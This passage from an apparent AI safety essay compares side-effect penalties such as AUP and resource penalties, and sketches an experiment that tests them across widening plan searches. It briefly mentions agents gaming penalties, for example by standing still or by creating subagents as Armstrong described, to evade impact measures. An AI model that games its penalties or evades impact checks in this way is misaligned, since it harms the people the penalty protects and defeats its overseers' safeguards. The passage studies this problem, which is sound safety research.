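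Turner's team also evaluated the agents in the environments where they had trained. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a different SafeLife method, used separate test environments. It trains a second, "virtual" safety agent meant to generalize across tasks, but this agent learns from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which a designer wouldn't have outside a simulation.

### A direct comparison with AUP

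Neither the SafeLife nor the 2019 gridworld experiments included an agent with a resource penalty. To compare the penalties directly, researchers could train four otherwise identical agents in the same environments, one with no penalty, one with a resource penalty, one with AUP, and one with a penalty on changes in the state.

Experimenters should match the agents on task success before comparing their side effects, because an agent that stands still gets a perfect side-effect score, as AUP did at a weight of 5. They could adjust each penalty until every agent completes, say, 80% of its tasks.

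Researchers would also need to measure side effects in a way that neither penalty uses. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a method that partly meets this need. They reveal the true goal after ten steps and score how well the agent can still pursue it, averaged over many goals that the agent never saw in training. This score is close to what AUP protects, so it might favour AUP. Counting other people's losses directly, such as missing records or leaked files, would make the test fairer.

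Each environment should contain harmful actions that use few resources, such as deleting a shared database, and harmless actions that use many, such as a long search in a sealed container. The experimenters could vary how common the low-resource harmful actions are, from none to one in a thousand to one in ten. Some of these actions should cause harms that AUP tends to miss, such as releasing a secret, so that the test doesn't unfairly favor AUP over the resource meter.

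The most informative test would have each agent compare 10 plans, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and would record the worst 1% of outcomes as well as the average. If resource use is a safe proxy to optimize, severe side effects shouldn't become more frequent as the search widens. AUP might fail this test too, because a wider search could also find tricks like Armstrong's subagents. The main comparison is which penalty fails at the smallest number of plans, and how severe the side effects are when each one fails.

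A hundred runs of this experiment might give a reasonable estimate of the correlation between resource use and impact. But to be 95% confident that an agent causes severe harm in fewer than one in a thousand runs, the experimenters would need about 3,000 runs with no severe harm.
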